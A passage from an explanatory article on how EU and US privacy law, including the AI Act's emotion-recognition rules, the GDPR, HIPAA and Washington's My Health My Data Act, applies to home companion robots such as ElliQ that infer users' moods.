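If the robot asked for permission too often, its requests would become another form of nagging, and people would start saying yes without listening. The most useful combination is probably a switch that physically stops the sensing, local processing of raw audio and video, and a specific request before any new kind of information leaves the home. Users should be able to set lasting preferences for routine sharing and reverse them by voice.

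### What the law covers

Under the European Union's AI Act, the rules for emotion recognition depend on where it is used. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as measurements of the face or voice. A language model that infers sadness from a written transcript alone seems to fall outside this definition, so the rules might apply to only one of two robots that make the same guess about the widow.

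| European rule | Does it apply to a robot at home? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Not to its use with the owner; possibly to its use with a paid carer who works there | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age or disability to distort behaviour in seriously harmful ways | Yes | 2 February 2025 |
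| AI Act: duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | Yes, if an organisation such as a care provider uses the robot; not if a private person does | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: "high-risk" duties, including risk management and human oversight | Yes, if the robot uses emotion recognition as the Act defines it | Originally 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 |
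| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes, for the company; not for purely personal use by the owner | 25 May 2018 |

Lawmakers banned emotion recognition at work and school partly because the science is doubtful and partly because employees and pupils can't easily refuse it. The scientific doubts apply equally at home. Someone who bought her own robot can refuse more easily, but refusing may still be hard for someone who depends on the relative or case manager who arranged the robot.

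The GDPR applies whether or not the software uses biometric data. It gives extra protection to health data, which would include an estimate that someone is depressed. Information about a passing emotion does not automatically count as health data. Companies often need explicit consent to use health data, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. They also need a legal basis for using a visitor's data. The regulation does not protect the data of people who have died, though countries can add their own rules.

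None of this currently helps ElliQ's customers, because Intuition Robotics offers the robot only in the United States. Participants in Bell and colleagues' study expected HIPAA to cover a robot used for medical purposes, but the law often does not.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers health information outside HIPAA, including information that companies infer with algorithms, and requires separate consent for much of the sharing. The Act probably covers mood estimates from an ElliQ that someone in Washington bought for herself. But it exempts government agencies and contractors that process data on their behalf, so it may not protect people whose robots Medicaid pays for.
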